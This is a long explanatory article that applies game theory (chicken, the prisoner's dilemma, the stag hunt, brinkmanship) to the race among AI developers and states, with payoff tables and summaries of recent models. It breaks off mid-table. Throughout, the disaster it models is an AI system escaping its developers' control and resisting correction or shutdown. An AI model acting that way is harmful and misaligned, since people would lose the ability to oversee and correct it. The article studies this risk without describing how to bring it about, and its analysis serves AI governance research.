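# Chicken and brinkmanship as a model of competition over dangerous AI

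## The game of chicken and brinkmanship

Chicken is a two-player game in which each side most wants to press on while the other gives way, but both get their worst outcome if neither gives way. It comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Writers on nuclear strategy have used it since around 1960 to model crises between armed states. Some people now apply it to the competition to build powerful AI, where the shared disaster would be an AI system that its developers can no longer control. In this model, each developer, or each government behind the developers, wants its rival to slow down, but would rather slow down itself than see the disaster happen.

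People who see competition over dangerous AI as a game of chicken often expect one side to yield in time. Critics object that the rivals are not playing chicken, either because yielding makes a side no safer if its rival carries on, or because an unsafe race has no prize worth winning.

### Two drivers, four outcomes

In the story behind the name, two drivers speed towards each other down the middle of a road. If only one swerves, that driver loses face and the other wins. If both swerve, neither is humiliated. If neither swerves, both may die. In the AI version, holding course becomes "racing" (developing at full speed) and swerving becomes "yielding" (slowing down or pausing). For simplicity, this section uses the same terms for the drivers.

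Game theorists give each outcome a number, called a payoff, that shows how much a player likes it. They customarily label the four payoffs with letters. When one player races and the other yields, the racer gets T, for temptation, and the yielder gets S, for sucker. Each player gets R, for reward, when both yield, and P, for punishment, when both race. In the table below, A's payoff comes first in each cell.

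| | B yields | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | R, R | S, T |
| **A races** | T, S | P, P |

The game is chicken when each player prefers winning (T) to a draw (R), a draw to backing down alone (S), and backing down alone to a crash (P), so that T > R > S > P.

To predict what two sensible players would do, game theorists look for an equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing only their own choice. When both players yield, each gets R, but either could get the higher payoff T by racing while the other still yields. Mutual yielding is therefore not an equilibrium, even though it is each player's second-best outcome.

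If A races and B yields, A gets T and cannot do better. B gets S, a poor payoff, but racing would give it P, which is worse. Neither gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium, as is the reverse case, in which B races and A yields. If both race, each gets P but could get S by yielding alone, so this is not an equilibrium.

That leaves two stable outcomes, and in each exactly one driver yields. Neither driver has a dominant strategy, meaning a choice that is better whatever the other does. The rule in W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* is to do the opposite of what you expect the other driver to do.

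The payoffs do not determine which player will yield, because the two players are in identical positions. The American economist Thomas Schelling (1960) posed the same puzzle in *The Strategy of Conflict* with two dynamite trucks that meet on a road wide enough for one. Each driver should back up if he thinks the other will not, and the other will not if he thinks the first one will, so the reasoning is circular. Schelling looked for the answer in the players' tactics, above all in commitment, a visible step by which a player removes its own option to yield or attaches a penalty to it.

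Chicken also has a third, mixed equilibrium, which applies when the players have no way of settling who should yield. Each side chooses at random, racing with the probability that leaves the other indifferent between racing and yielding. If A raced more often than that, B would do best to yield every time, and if A raced less often, B would do best to race every time.

Suppose T is 7, R is 6, S is 2 and P is 0. Each side then races one time in three, and they crash one time in nine. On average each gets about 4.7, less than the 6 each would get if both yielded. If the crash is much worse, with P at −100 and the other numbers unchanged, each side races only about once in a hundred times, and they crash about once in ten thousand. A worse crash therefore makes racing rarer in this equilibrium, but never eliminates it as long as T is larger than R.

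### Three neighbouring games

Two comparisons distinguish chicken from the other games that people propose for the same situations. The first is whether a player whose rival yields does better by racing (T) or by yielding as well (R). The second is whether a player whose rival races does better by racing as well (P) or by yielding alone (S).

| Game | Payoff order | Best reply to a rival that yields | Best reply to a rival that races |
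|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | Race | Yield |
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Race | Race |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | Yield | Race |
| Harmony | R > T and S > P | Yield | Yield |

Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma have the same best and second-best outcomes. They differ only in the order of the other two outcomes. The crash is worst in chicken, and yielding alone is worst in the prisoner's dilemma.

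In a prisoner's dilemma, proof that a rival will race doesn't change what a player should do, since racing was the better choice anyway. In chicken, the same proof is a reason to yield, because yielding is better than having both sides race. This gives each side a motive to look as determined as it can. W. W. Norton describes the winner as the driver whose bluster, swagger or past reputation persuades the other driver that she is more willing to risk a crash.

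In a stag hunt, each side prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other, so a believable promise to yield makes it safe for the rival to yield as well. In chicken, the same promise gives the rival a reason to race. A government that thinks it is in a stag hunt but is really in chicken would therefore harm itself by being open about its willingness to stop, at least if it made the promise without getting one in return. In harmony, each side prefers to yield whatever the other says, so such promises make no difference.

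### From the road to nuclear strategy

The comparison between chicken and world politics goes back to the philosopher Bertrand Russell's *Common sense and nuclear warfare* (1959). The book criticized the policy associated with John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's Secretary of State, who had said that getting to the verge of war without getting into it was a necessary art. Adlai Stevenson, Eisenhower's Democratic opponent, probably coined the word "brinkmanship" in 1956 to mock Dulles. Russell wrote that the policy came from a sport of "youthful degenerates", in which two fast cars start from opposite ends of a long straight road, each with the wheels of one side on the white line. He complained that people call the game decadent when boys risk only their own lives, yet each side admires the wisdom and courage of its own statesmen when they play it with the lives of hundreds of millions.

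Russell thought that the game might be played safely a few times, but that eventually both governments would dread losing face more than nuclear annihilation, and neither would swerve. In the notation above, he was predicting that S would fall below P, which would turn chicken into a prisoner's dilemma in which both sides race. His forecast is a warning that the order of the payoffs depends on how the players feel about the outcomes, and that it can change while they play.

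Scholars soon began writing about the game. Schelling returned to it in *Arms and Influence* (1966), which discusses chicken by name in a chapter on the manipulation of risk. In the same year Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah published "The Game of Chicken", which studied the game in the laboratory. *2 × 2 games played once*, a later article on such experiments, cites their work for chicken as a model of "strategic preemption", a situation that rewards whoever claims the tough position first. It explains that such games became popular with researchers because an experimenter can teach one to a volunteer in a few minutes and get simple numbers back. By 1972 one bibliography of experimental games listed about 1,000 items.

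Glenn Snyder's article "'Prisoner's Dilemma' and 'Chicken' Models in International Politics" (1971) compared the two games as models of how states deal with one another. The article began as the first working paper of a research programme that also produced thirteen case studies, according to *The Deterrence Project*, an account of that programme.

Textbooks still use the two games for different situations. W. W. Norton gives arms races as an example of the prisoner's dilemma and nuclear crises as the usual example of chicken. The AI case is hard to classify by resemblance alone, because a long build-up of capability looks like an arms race, while a contest in which both sides fear the same disaster looks like a crisis. Classifying it requires checking whether the payoff from mutual defection (P) is worse than the payoff from cooperating while the other side defects (S).

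Biologists arrived at the same game by studying conflict between animals. In the hawk–dove game, which goes back to John Maynard Smith and George Price's "The Logic of Animal Conflict" (1973), two animals contest a resource worth V. A "hawk" is ready to fight for it, and a "dove" only makes threatening displays. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk takes V and the dove gets nothing. Two doves get V/2 each on average. Two hawks fight until one is injured, a loss of C, so each can expect (V − C)/2. If C is greater than V, that figure is negative, so an animal facing a hawk does better as a dove, and the game is chicken. If C is less than V, an animal does better as a hawk whatever the other does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

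The biological version also suggests how real players might settle who yields, which the game itself leaves open. They can use a difference between them that both can see, even if it isn't a good reason for either one to yield. In most cases the animal that already holds a territory fights for it and the intruder retreats. But the opposite convention would be just as stable, and in one species of spider the occupant leaves when an invader appears.

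### Brinkmanship

Brinkmanship means pressuring a rival by gradually raising a risk of disaster that neither side fully controls. The rival feels pressure because it shares the risk and can end it by giving way.

Schelling argued that a brink is a curved slope that gets steeper towards the chasm, rather than the sharp edge of a cliff where a person can stand firmly, look down and decide whether to jump. The slope is uneven, and neither the people on it nor those watching can tell exactly how much the next step raises the risk of a fall. Someone who walks onto it roped to an adversary may slip despite every effort not to, and will drag the adversary along.

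Chicken and brinkmanship are different models, though people often use the terms interchangeably. In chicken, each player makes a single choice between racing and yielding, and a crash follows only if both race. In brinkmanship, which Schelling pictured as a slope, the players choose how much danger to create, and chance determines whether disaster follows. *Escalation Bargaining* criticizes the standard chicken game for leaving out escalation, which is a problem if the players' final choices depend on how they got there.

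Other game theorists have added time to the model. In *We haven’t got but one more day*, Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) treat the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as a dynamic game of chicken in which the United States and the Soviet Union both practise brinkmanship over nuclear missiles in Cuba. They link renewed interest in the subject to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and to talk of a conflict between the United States and China.

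### Who plays in the AI case

The players may be companies or states. The companies include the American developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. The states are usually the United States and China. Because there are more than two companies, fitting them into a two-by-two table requires simplifying, for example by including only the frontrunner (the developer ahead in capability) and the laggard closest behind it.

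A company races by training and releasing more capable systems as fast as it can, and yields by slowing or pausing that work. A state races by backing its developers or leaving them free to go at full speed, and yields by holding them back. A government may urge on a company that would like to yield, but it can also make all the companies under its authority slow down together, which no single company can do.

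The crash usually represents loss of control, in which an AI system pursues ends that its developers did not intend and they can no longer correct it or shut it down. In some arguments it instead represents a war, or sabotage by a state that fears its rival is about to win. Either way, the harm would reach far beyond the players, as it would have in the nuclear crises that worried Russell.

W. W. Norton cautions that games as simple as these are closer to metaphors than to accurate descriptions of world politics, and chicken fits AI imperfectly in two ways. First, a driver who swerves avoids the crash, but a developer that yields may still suffer if its rival races on alone and loses control of its system. S then includes some of the disaster that the table reserves for P. Second, catastrophe is not certain when both sides race, so P is an average of catastrophe and a race that ends well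 for somebody, weighted by their probabilities. P falls below S only if catastrophe is likely enough, or bad enough, to outweigh what a player hopes to win.

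## When competition over dangerous AI has the payoffs of chicken

An AI race has the payoffs of chicken when each side prefers racing while the rival yields (T) to mutual restraint (R), and prefers yielding while the rival races (S) to both sides racing (P). *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda, calls T − R "greed" and P − S "fear". Players in chicken have greed but no fear, players in a prisoner's dilemma have both, and players in a stag hunt have only fear.

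Which game the rivals are in depends on how dangerous the technology is, how much danger a second racer adds, and how much a side loses by coming second. The technology's danger alone doesn't determine the game, because it is present whenever anyone races.

### One risk, however many race

In August 2026 a philosophy teacher published *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed AI risk. The post responds to people who think no treaty could stop the race to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. One of them, Hunter Ash, had argued that deterrence works for nuclear weapons because a country can build them without using them, whereas building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act. A country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with, so he thought restraint made sense only if the chance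 of doom was "well north of 50%".

The post's author tests this with a small model. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing changes and each gets 0. A side that gets there first and keeps control of its system wins W, and the other side gets L, the payoff from losing. With probability p the winner loses control, and then both sides get D, for doom, which is a large negative number. If both race, each has an equal chance of finishing first. A side's payoffs are then:

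- R = 0 if both yield
- T = (1 − p)W + pD if it races alone
- S = (1 − p)L + pD if it yields alone
- P = (1 − p)(W + L)/2 + pD if both race

Racing alone beats mutual restraint (T > R) when the expected gain, (1 − p)W, exceeds the expected harm, p|D|, where |D| is the absolute value of D. This is true when p is below W/(W + |D|), and the game is then a prisoner's dilemma. When p is above that threshold, R > T and the game is a stag hunt, in which an agreement to stop can hold.

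The threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if doom is 99 times as bad. Ash's figure of 50% is correct only for someone who thinks doom is exactly as bad as winning is good. According to the post, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have both given probabilities of 10% or more, so by their own estimates an agreement could be feasible. That inference also depends on their view of D. A commenter pointed out that a leader who hopes superintelligence will save him from dying of old age might value winning very highly.

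Neither T nor R includes the payoff from losing, so the threshold does not depend on it. Fear of losing, however strong, therefore cannot turn this stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma.

Chicken also requires S to be greater than P, and in this model it never is. The difference is P − S = (1 − p)(W − L)/2, which is positive as long as winning is better than losing and success is possible. If one side races, the other therefore always does better by racing too. In the post's model, the first superintelligence can defeat or prevent any later one, so only the winner's system can cause the disaster. Two racers then create no more risk than one, and a side that joins the race gains an even chance of winning at no extra danger. In the driving story, the car that swerves would be as likely to crash as the car that doesn't. D also cancels out of the subtraction, which is the basis for the claim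 that the size of the catastrophe does not matter.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, make a similar assumption in a model that unfolds over time. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, while safety research advances at its own steady pace. Disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, and the hazard depends only on how far ahead that firm is. When the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium, but lasting mutual restraint from a level start is not. When it is intermediate, racing and restraint are both equilibria. When it is high, restraint is an equilibrium, but a race in which both firms always go at full speed is not.

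These ranges correspond roughly to the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and harmony. One of the paper's examples from the middle range shows why yielding alone fails there. A firm with a small lead slows to the pace of safety while its rival races on. It gets a short period without danger, but the rival catches up and the race resumes. The firm earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing at once, whereas in chicken it would earn more by yielding to a rival that races.

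In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) make the same two comparisons separately in a model of two states, one ahead of the other. For each state, they calculate how bad a loss of control must be for it to prefer pausing, first when its rival pauses and then when its rival races. They assume racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The game would be chicken if a loss of control were bad enough to make a state pause when its rival races, but not bad enough to make it pause when its rival pauses. None of the four "strategic worlds" they identify has this form. In Preemption, both states race, and this world includes the prisoner's dilemma. Trust is a stag hunt, and Safe Harmony is a harmony game.

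The remaining world, called Subversion, looks more like chicken because one state pauses while the other races. It differs from chicken, where either side could yield, in that the frontrunner is always the one that pauses. The frontrunner fears catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake.

### When each racer adds its own risk

Suppose instead that either side's system can cause the disaster, and that each racer brings an independent risk p. This variant of the LessWrong model is this reference's own. R, T and S stay as they were, because at most one side races in those outcomes. Only P changes. Both systems must now stay under control, which happens with probability (1 − p)², so

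P = (1 − p)²(W + L)/2 + [1 − (1 − p)²]D.

The table sets W at 1 and D at −9 throughout. In every row but the last, losing is worth 0, the same as if nobody had built anything.

| Assumptions | T | R | S | P | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared risk, p = 8% | 0.20 | 0 | −0.72 | −0.26 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Independent risks, p = 8% | 0.20 | 0 | −0.72 | −0.96 | Chicken |
| One shared risk, p = 12% | −0.20 | 0 | −1.08 | −0.64 | Stag hunt |
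| Independent risks, p = 12% | −0.20 | 0 | −1.08 | −1.64 | Harmony |
| Independent risks, p = 8%, L = −1 | 0.20 | 0 | −1.64 | −1.38 | Prisoner's dilemma |

At 8% each, two independent risks combine to about 15.4%, which makes mutual racing worse than yielding alone and turns the prisoner's dilemma into chicken. At 12%, racing alone is already worse than mutual restraint, and independent risks turn the stag hunt into harmony. The post's author anticipates part of this in a comment, noting that if a loser's uncontrolled AI could also cause doom, harmony would cover the whole upper range of probabilities.

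If losing is worth 0, the game is chicken exactly when the expected harm from one racer, p|D|, is less than the expected prize, (1 − p)W, but more than half of it. In that range, racing is worth it against an idle rival but not against an active one, because joining a rival who is already racing adds nearly as much danger as racing alone but brings only half the chance of winning.

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game is chicken when the risk per racer is between about 5.3% and 10%. Between about 2.7% and 5.3% it is a prisoner's dilemma, and at still lower risks it is a "deadlock", in which both sides would rather race together than stop together. The range for chicken is about 0.5% to 1% if doom is 99 times as bad as winning is good, and 33% to 50% if doom is only as bad as winning is good. At the 15% risk that Roussel and colleagues assume for their model, a player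 in this variant is in chicken if it thinks doom is between 2.8 and 5.7 times as bad as winning is good. In every case the top of the range is at most about twice the bottom, which is narrow compared with how much people's estimates of the danger differ.

Independence is a strong assumption. Two developers who use similar methods may make the same mistake, in which case the second adds little risk. But a developer with a close rival may also test its systems less, which raises the risk. Either way, the figure to calculate is the total risk when both race. If one racer alone creates an 8% risk, with W, L and D as before, yielding is better than mutual racing once the total risk from two racers exceeds about 12.8%. Full independence gives 15.4%, so the game is still chicken if the two risks overlap a fair amount. It would also be chicken if only the winner's system mattered and competition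 raised that system's risk from 8% to 13%.

Economic models give some support to each possibility. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) assumes that each lab's most advanced system adds its own hazard and that a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them stand to gain. The hazards add up, which has the same effect as treating the risks as independent. When Gan holds the hazard per lab fixed, total risk rises with the number of labs in all the calculated cases, from one lab to five. Gan also cites work by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which the value of arriving first weakens the incentive to be careful. These results depend on the models' assumptions, and nobody has measured how much risk a second developer adds.

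The gap between developers probably matters too. A developer that is years behind has a weaker system, which is less able to cause a catastrophe by itself, so the single-risk model fits that case better. Two developers a few weeks apart are closer to the independent-risk variant.

### What losing costs

In the last row of the table, the two risks are independent, but the game is again a prisoner's dilemma. The only change is that losing is now as bad as winning is good. A side that yields alone gets −1.64 and a side in a mutual race gets −1.38, so a state that expects the winner to dominate it prefers to race, even though that nearly doubles the risk of catastrophe.

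At a risk of 8%, the game remains chicken as long as losing is less than about half as bad as winning is good (L above −0.48). If losing is as bad as winning is good, as assumed in the LessWrong post, equal and independent risks can't produce chicken. Chicken requires p to be above W/|D|, so that yielding alone beats mutual racing, and below W/(W + |D|), so that racing alone beats mutual restraint. No p meets both conditions, because the second number is always smaller than the first. The game could then be chicken only if competition made each racer more dangerous than it is when racing alone.

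Whether the AI race is chicken therefore depends partly on what happens to the runner-up, which has little to do with AI safety. A company that finishes second may keep its customers and stay profitable, while a government may fear permanent subordination. The same race could then be chicken for two companies and a prisoner's dilemma for the two governments behind them. In the discussion under the post, one commenter argued that if the two sides share many values, the future would probably still be governed by most of the loser's values even if the rival won, and the author agreed. On that view, losing is fairly mild and chicken is more plausible.

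A milder defeat has a different effect in the model of Roussel and colleagues, where a smaller advantage for the winner allows a mutual pause to be stable even when catastrophe would be less severe. In the independent-risk variant, raising L doesn't change T or R. It only makes yielding alone more bearable, so one side pauses and the other carries on.

In Gan's model, how labs respond to a rival can depend on how much they lose by coming second. All labs start out equally fast, and one slows down slightly. The others also slow down if the prize for commercial leadership is large relative to the value each lab keeps whether or not it leads, and they speed up if it is relatively small. The threshold for this ratio is N(N − 2), where N is the number of labs. With two labs the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down, which is the opposite of what a chicken player would do.

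This is probably because some lab always wins the prize in this model. If both labs hold back, each keeps an even chance of winning it, and a lab that falls behind loses roughly what its rival gains, so the situation resembles the last row of the table.

With three labs, the dividing ratio is 3, the same as in Gan's baseline. A small slowdown by one lab therefore has no effect on its rivals, but a large one does. If one lab cuts capability research from 50% of its computing power to almost nothing, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, a drop just over a quarter as large as if the same limit bound all three. Gan chose these numbers to illustrate a scenario, not to estimate the real risk. But the example shows that a shared, additive hazard is not enough to give the competition the payoffs of chicken.

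### How often each side would race

The chicken case in the table has independent risks of 8% and payoffs of 0.20, 0, −0.72 and −0.96. It has two equilibria in which one side races and the other yields. The racer gets 0.20 and the yielder gets −0.72.

The yielder's loss comes entirely from the racer's 8% risk of failure, which remains after the yielder has stopped. A side yields because doing so cuts the risk from about 15.4% to 8%.

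If nothing determines which side should yield, each may race with some probability, as in the mixed equilibrium. Racing raises a side's payoff by 0.20 when the rival yields and lowers it by 0.239 when the rival races. The expected gain and loss are equal when the rival races with probability 0.20/(0.20 + 0.239), or about 0.46. Both sides then race at the same time in about 21% of cases, and the overall chance of catastrophe is about 7.2%. Each side's average payoff is −0.33, compared with 0 under mutual restraint.

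If catastrophe is slightly worse, with D at −10, the gain from racing alone over mutual restraint shrinks to 0.12, and the loss from racing against a racer instead of holding back grows to 0.313. The probability that each side races then falls to 0.28, and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 4.4%. Once D drops below −11.5, racing alone is worse than mutual restraint, and neither side races. A worse crash could not rule out going straight in the driving version of chicken, because a driver who goes straight while the other swerves does not crash. A lone AI racer can still cause a catastrophe, so a lower D reduces T as well as P.

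These calculations assume that both sides agree on p. Suppose A thinks that each racer brings a risk of 8%, while B thinks it is 4%. By its own estimate, B gets 0.60 from racing alone, −0.24 from a mutual race and −0.36 from yielding alone. B is in a prisoner's dilemma and will race whatever A does. If A knows this, A's best reply is to yield. The only equilibrium is then for B to race and A to yield, so the side that worries less about the technology builds it.

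### Where the games predict different things

An agreement that both sides yield is unstable in both chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, but the two games differ in what the victim of cheating does next. In a prisoner's dilemma, the victim would rather race than keep yielding, so its threat to race is believable. Fudenberg and Koh use such a threat to sustain restraint in their middle range of hazard. Both firms hold back until one races, and then both race forever. The threat works because mutual racing is an equilibrium in that range, which it isn't in chicken. In the example above, a side that discovers cheating gets −0.72 if it keeps yielding and −0.96 if it retaliates, so the cheater can expect it to keep yielding.

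For the same reason, inspections accomplish less in chicken than people might hope. Proof that a rival is secretly racing helps only if it leads to a penalty, such as sanctions, that doesn't require the victim to race. The LessWrong post argues that in a stag hunt, by contrast, a treaty strictly speaking needs no enforcement, and the hard part is verification and assurance. How quickly cheating is discovered also matters. In a version of Fudenberg and Koh's model where firms can hide new capabilities for a fixed time before deployment, restraint in the middle range survives only if that time is short enough, because otherwise a cheater can build a large lead before its rival responds.

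Economists who study conflict distinguish games of strategic complements from games of strategic substitutes. A player in a game of complements has more reason to be aggressive the more likely its opponent is to be aggressive, while a player in a game of substitutes has less. *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* treats the stag hunt, in which fear of aggression leads to more aggression, as the standard case of complements, and chicken as the standard case of substitutes.

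Baliga and Sjöström, in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, add an outsider with an extreme agenda who can send a public message to both players. If each player's aggression encourages the other's (strategic complements), a hawkish outsider can set off aggression on both sides. If it discourages the other's (strategic substitutes), as in chicken, a hawkish outsider achieves nothing, but a dovish one can make one player more dovish and the other more hawkish. If the AI race is chicken, a public appeal for restraint might persuade one developer to slow down and encourage its rival to speed up.

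A worse catastrophe also has different effects in each game. In chicken, it makes racing less likely in the mixed equilibrium. In a prisoner's dilemma, it affects behavior only if it changes the order of the payoffs. With independent risks of 4% and L at 0, for example, doubling the harm of doom from 9 to 18 turns a prisoner's dilemma into chicken. In a stag hunt, it makes restraint easier to sustain. In the table's stag hunt, a side prefers to yield as long as it thinks the chance that its rival will race is below 31%. If D falls from −9 to −12, that threshold rises to 56%.

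These results hold for single choices between two options. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjostrom, 2020) studies a richer bargaining game and finds that the probability of conflict can rise or fall as the losses from conflict grow. The game has strategic complements when those losses are small and the advantage of moving first is large, and strategic substitutes otherwise. This fits the idea that very severe disasters favour the logic of chicken, but because larger losses can also make conflict more likely, we should be cautious about assuming that more fear always means less racing.

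In the table below, "moving first" means making a visible, irreversible choice before the rival chooses. It does not mean building the technology first.

| | Chicken | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreement that both yield** | Unstable, and the victim of cheating does best to keep yielding | Unstable, but the threat to race in return is believable | Stable while each side expects the other to comply |
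| **Moving first** | Pays if the first mover races, because the rival then yields | Makes no difference, because the rival races anyway | Pays if the first mover yields, because the rival then yields too |
| **Worse catastrophe** | Racing becomes rarer, and stops once T falls below R | No effect until the order of the payoffs changes | Restraint survives more distrust |
| **Verification** | Exposes cheating, but needs a separate penalty to deter it | Tells the victim when to retaliate or impose a penalty | Can be enough by itself |
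| **Convincing a rival that one will race** | The rival yields | The rival races, as it would have done anyway | The rival races, and both end up worse off |

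## The view that one side will yield

The argument that one side will yield assumes that racing against a rival is more dangerous than developing alone, and that losing to a rival with a safe system is tolerable. If both assumptions are true, a developer or government that faces a determined rival does better to slow down than to race. The two sides then compete over which of them has to slow down.

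### Why AI competition might be chicken

*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, supports the first premise. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most things people can.) They say a racer sacrifices some safety for a competitive advantage, and speed leaves less time for careful development and for society to adapt. If so, a second racer makes the first one more dangerous, in addition to any risk from the second racer's own system.

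A government would also have selfish reasons to fear the crash. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven based on the paper by Roussel and colleagues, argues that a conventional weapon endangers the state that builds it through the enemy's response, while an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten its developer directly, so even a purely selfish state has a motive to avoid one.

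The second premise depends on what a winner would do with its power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that develops powerful AI and gains a decisive strategic advantage over another. If the leader doesn't exploit that advantage, both states receive a peaceful dividend. The other state can't be sure beforehand that the leader will show restraint, so it has to rely on an estimate of the probability and any signals the leader sends.

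That probability can decide whether the game is chicken. In the earlier example, each racer brings an independent 8% risk, and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. Suppose that losing to a restrained winner is neither good nor bad, while losing to an exploitative one is as bad as winning is good. If its rival races, a racer then does better to yield when it thinks the chance of restraint is above about 52%. A frontrunner could therefore encourage its rival to yield by credibly promising to treat the loser well. In chicken, promising to slow down would instead encourage the rival to race.

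Chicken fits best if two states have each finished a superintelligence but not released it, and neither knows whether its system is safe. Each would like to be the only one to release, but two releases would be more dangerous than one. Each state faces a single choice, as the drivers do. Such situations may be rare, though, because a developer normally has many chances to slow down before its system is finished, and its rival can respond each time.

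People who compare AI competition to a nuclear crisis don't always expect either side to yield. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) likens the AI companies to the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cuban missile crisis, when both were willing to push the world to the brink of nuclear war for a strategic advantage. It concludes that only global coordination can solve such "games". The Soviet Union withdrew its missiles before a war began, but one crisis ending well is weak evidence about how the next will end.

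Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept the first premise, that competition adds danger, but argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race. In chicken, by contrast, a player who sees a rival racing has a reason to stop. The added danger is therefore not enough to make a rival yield unless the rival also thinks the danger outweighs what it would gain by joining the race.

### A frontrunner that can afford to pause

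Two formal models produce an outcome in which one side holds back while the other races. In the first, by Roussel and colleagues, each of two states either races or pauses, and four quantities determine which is better for it:

- The capability gap measures how far the frontrunner is ahead in computing power, research and other resources. At zero the states are level.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0 to 1. A state gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, and 1 minus the winner's advantage if its rival wins safely. At 1, the winner takes everything.
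- The cost of lost control, C, is how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be compared with how good a safe win would be. Both states bear this cost, whoever causes it.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, reflects doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. When σ is low, a small difference in capability or speed nearly settles who wins.

Each state also has a safety level, s, which is 1 if it pauses and 0.85 if it races. The winner's safety level is the probability that its system stays under control, so a state that races and wins has a 15% risk of losing control. That figure is based on surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as a permanent loss of control.

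If the winner takes everything, a state's expected payoff is

(chance of winning) × [s − (1 − s)C] − (chance of losing) × (1 − s′)C,

where s′ is the rival's safety level. Racing while the rival pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ.

If the two states are evenly matched, σ is 0.2 and the winner takes everything, the formulas give Preemption (both race) when C is below 0.76, Trust (either both race or both pause) when it is between 0.76 and 2.16, and Safe Harmony (both pause) when it is higher. Subversion, in which only the frontrunner pauses, doesn't occur between evenly matched states. With the other settings unchanged, it requires the frontrunner to have more than about a 64% chance of winning when both make the same choice.

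Suppose the frontrunner's base chance is 90%. B is then 0.15/0.2 = 0.75, so racing alone multiplies a state's odds of winning by about 2.12. A laggard that races while the frontrunner pauses raises its chance of winning from 10% to 19%. The table shows the payoffs when losing control is as bad as winning is good (C = 1), with the frontrunner's payoff first.

| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
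| **Frontrunner pauses** | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.78, 0.13 |
| **Frontrunner races** | 0.67, −0.09 | 0.62, −0.07 |

The frontrunner does better by pausing, and the laggard does better by racing, whatever the other does. The frontrunner has the preferences of a player in the game called harmony, and the laggard has those of a player in a prisoner's dilemma. Neither can gain by looking determined, because the other would not change its choice.

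The frontrunner pauses here at any C above 0. If it races, it loses control in 15% of its victories, and so loses the prize even if there is no further harm. Against a paused laggard, racing raises its chance of winning from 90% to 95% but lowers its chance of winning safely to 81%. Against a racing laggard, it wins safely 81% of the time if it pauses and about 77% if it races.

The laggard has much less to protect. If the frontrunner pauses, the laggard pauses too only when C is above 2.17, meaning that losing control is at least slightly more than twice as bad as winning is good. Below that value, it races. If the frontrunner races, the threshold rises to 4.70.

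In this example, one-sided restraint is much safer than a race. Only the laggard's system can cause a catastrophe, and the laggard wins 19% of the time, so the overall risk is 2.9%, compared with 15% if both race.

The frontrunner gives up little for this safety, since a state that "pauses" in this model can still build superintelligence first. Roussel and colleagues describe the choice as a moratorium, but they give it payoffs closer to those of careful development, which is slower and removes the danger. If the frontrunner had to stop work altogether, its chance of winning would fall by much more than nine percentage points.

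The result also depends on how much speed matters. If σ is 0.1 and the frontrunner's base chance is still 90%, racing multiplies a state's odds by about 4.5. The frontrunner then pauses against a racing laggard only if C is above 0.97, and otherwise both race. A smaller prize makes the laggard more cautious. If σ is again 0.2 and the winner's advantage is 0.7 rather than 1, the laggard stops racing against a paused frontrunner once C reaches 1.22.

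None of the four worlds is chicken because, wherever C is high enough to matter, a state needs a higher C to pause against a racing rival than against a paused one. In the formulas, racing against a paused rival multiplies a state's odds by e^B, and pausing against a racing rival divides them by e^B. The second is the worse mistake unless the speed advantage is so small that both states would pause anyway.

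The model also assumes that the race ends when somebody wins, so only the winner's safety level counts. Roussel and colleagues list this as a limitation, because a loser might carry on and build its own superintelligence, which would change the risk of losing control. The risk from that second system could turn the game into chicken. *The Selfish Moratorium* says current investment suggests that the major powers still expect to gain more than they lose by racing, and it does not claim that states will pause.

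### A leader that waits for its rival

In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, a firm's speed runs from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). The safety threshold is the level that safety research, or institutions' readiness, has reached, and it rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. The hazard (the rate at which disaster arrives) is zero until the more capable firm passes the threshold. A firm that pauses above the threshold remains in danger until the threshold catches up. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

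Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. The leader may also race for a while, but then it waits for its rival or for safety. If the leader is already at the threshold, it advances only as fast as safety does. Once the firms are level at the threshold, both keep to that speed, which they call pacing.

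The equilibria depend on how dangerous racing is compared with how profitable it is. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises, and shrinks at a lower rate β as its rival's rises. An "effective hazard" summarises the danger as the constant hazard that would give permanent racing from the threshold the same value as it has under the actual, changing hazard.

| Effective hazard | Result when the firms compete |
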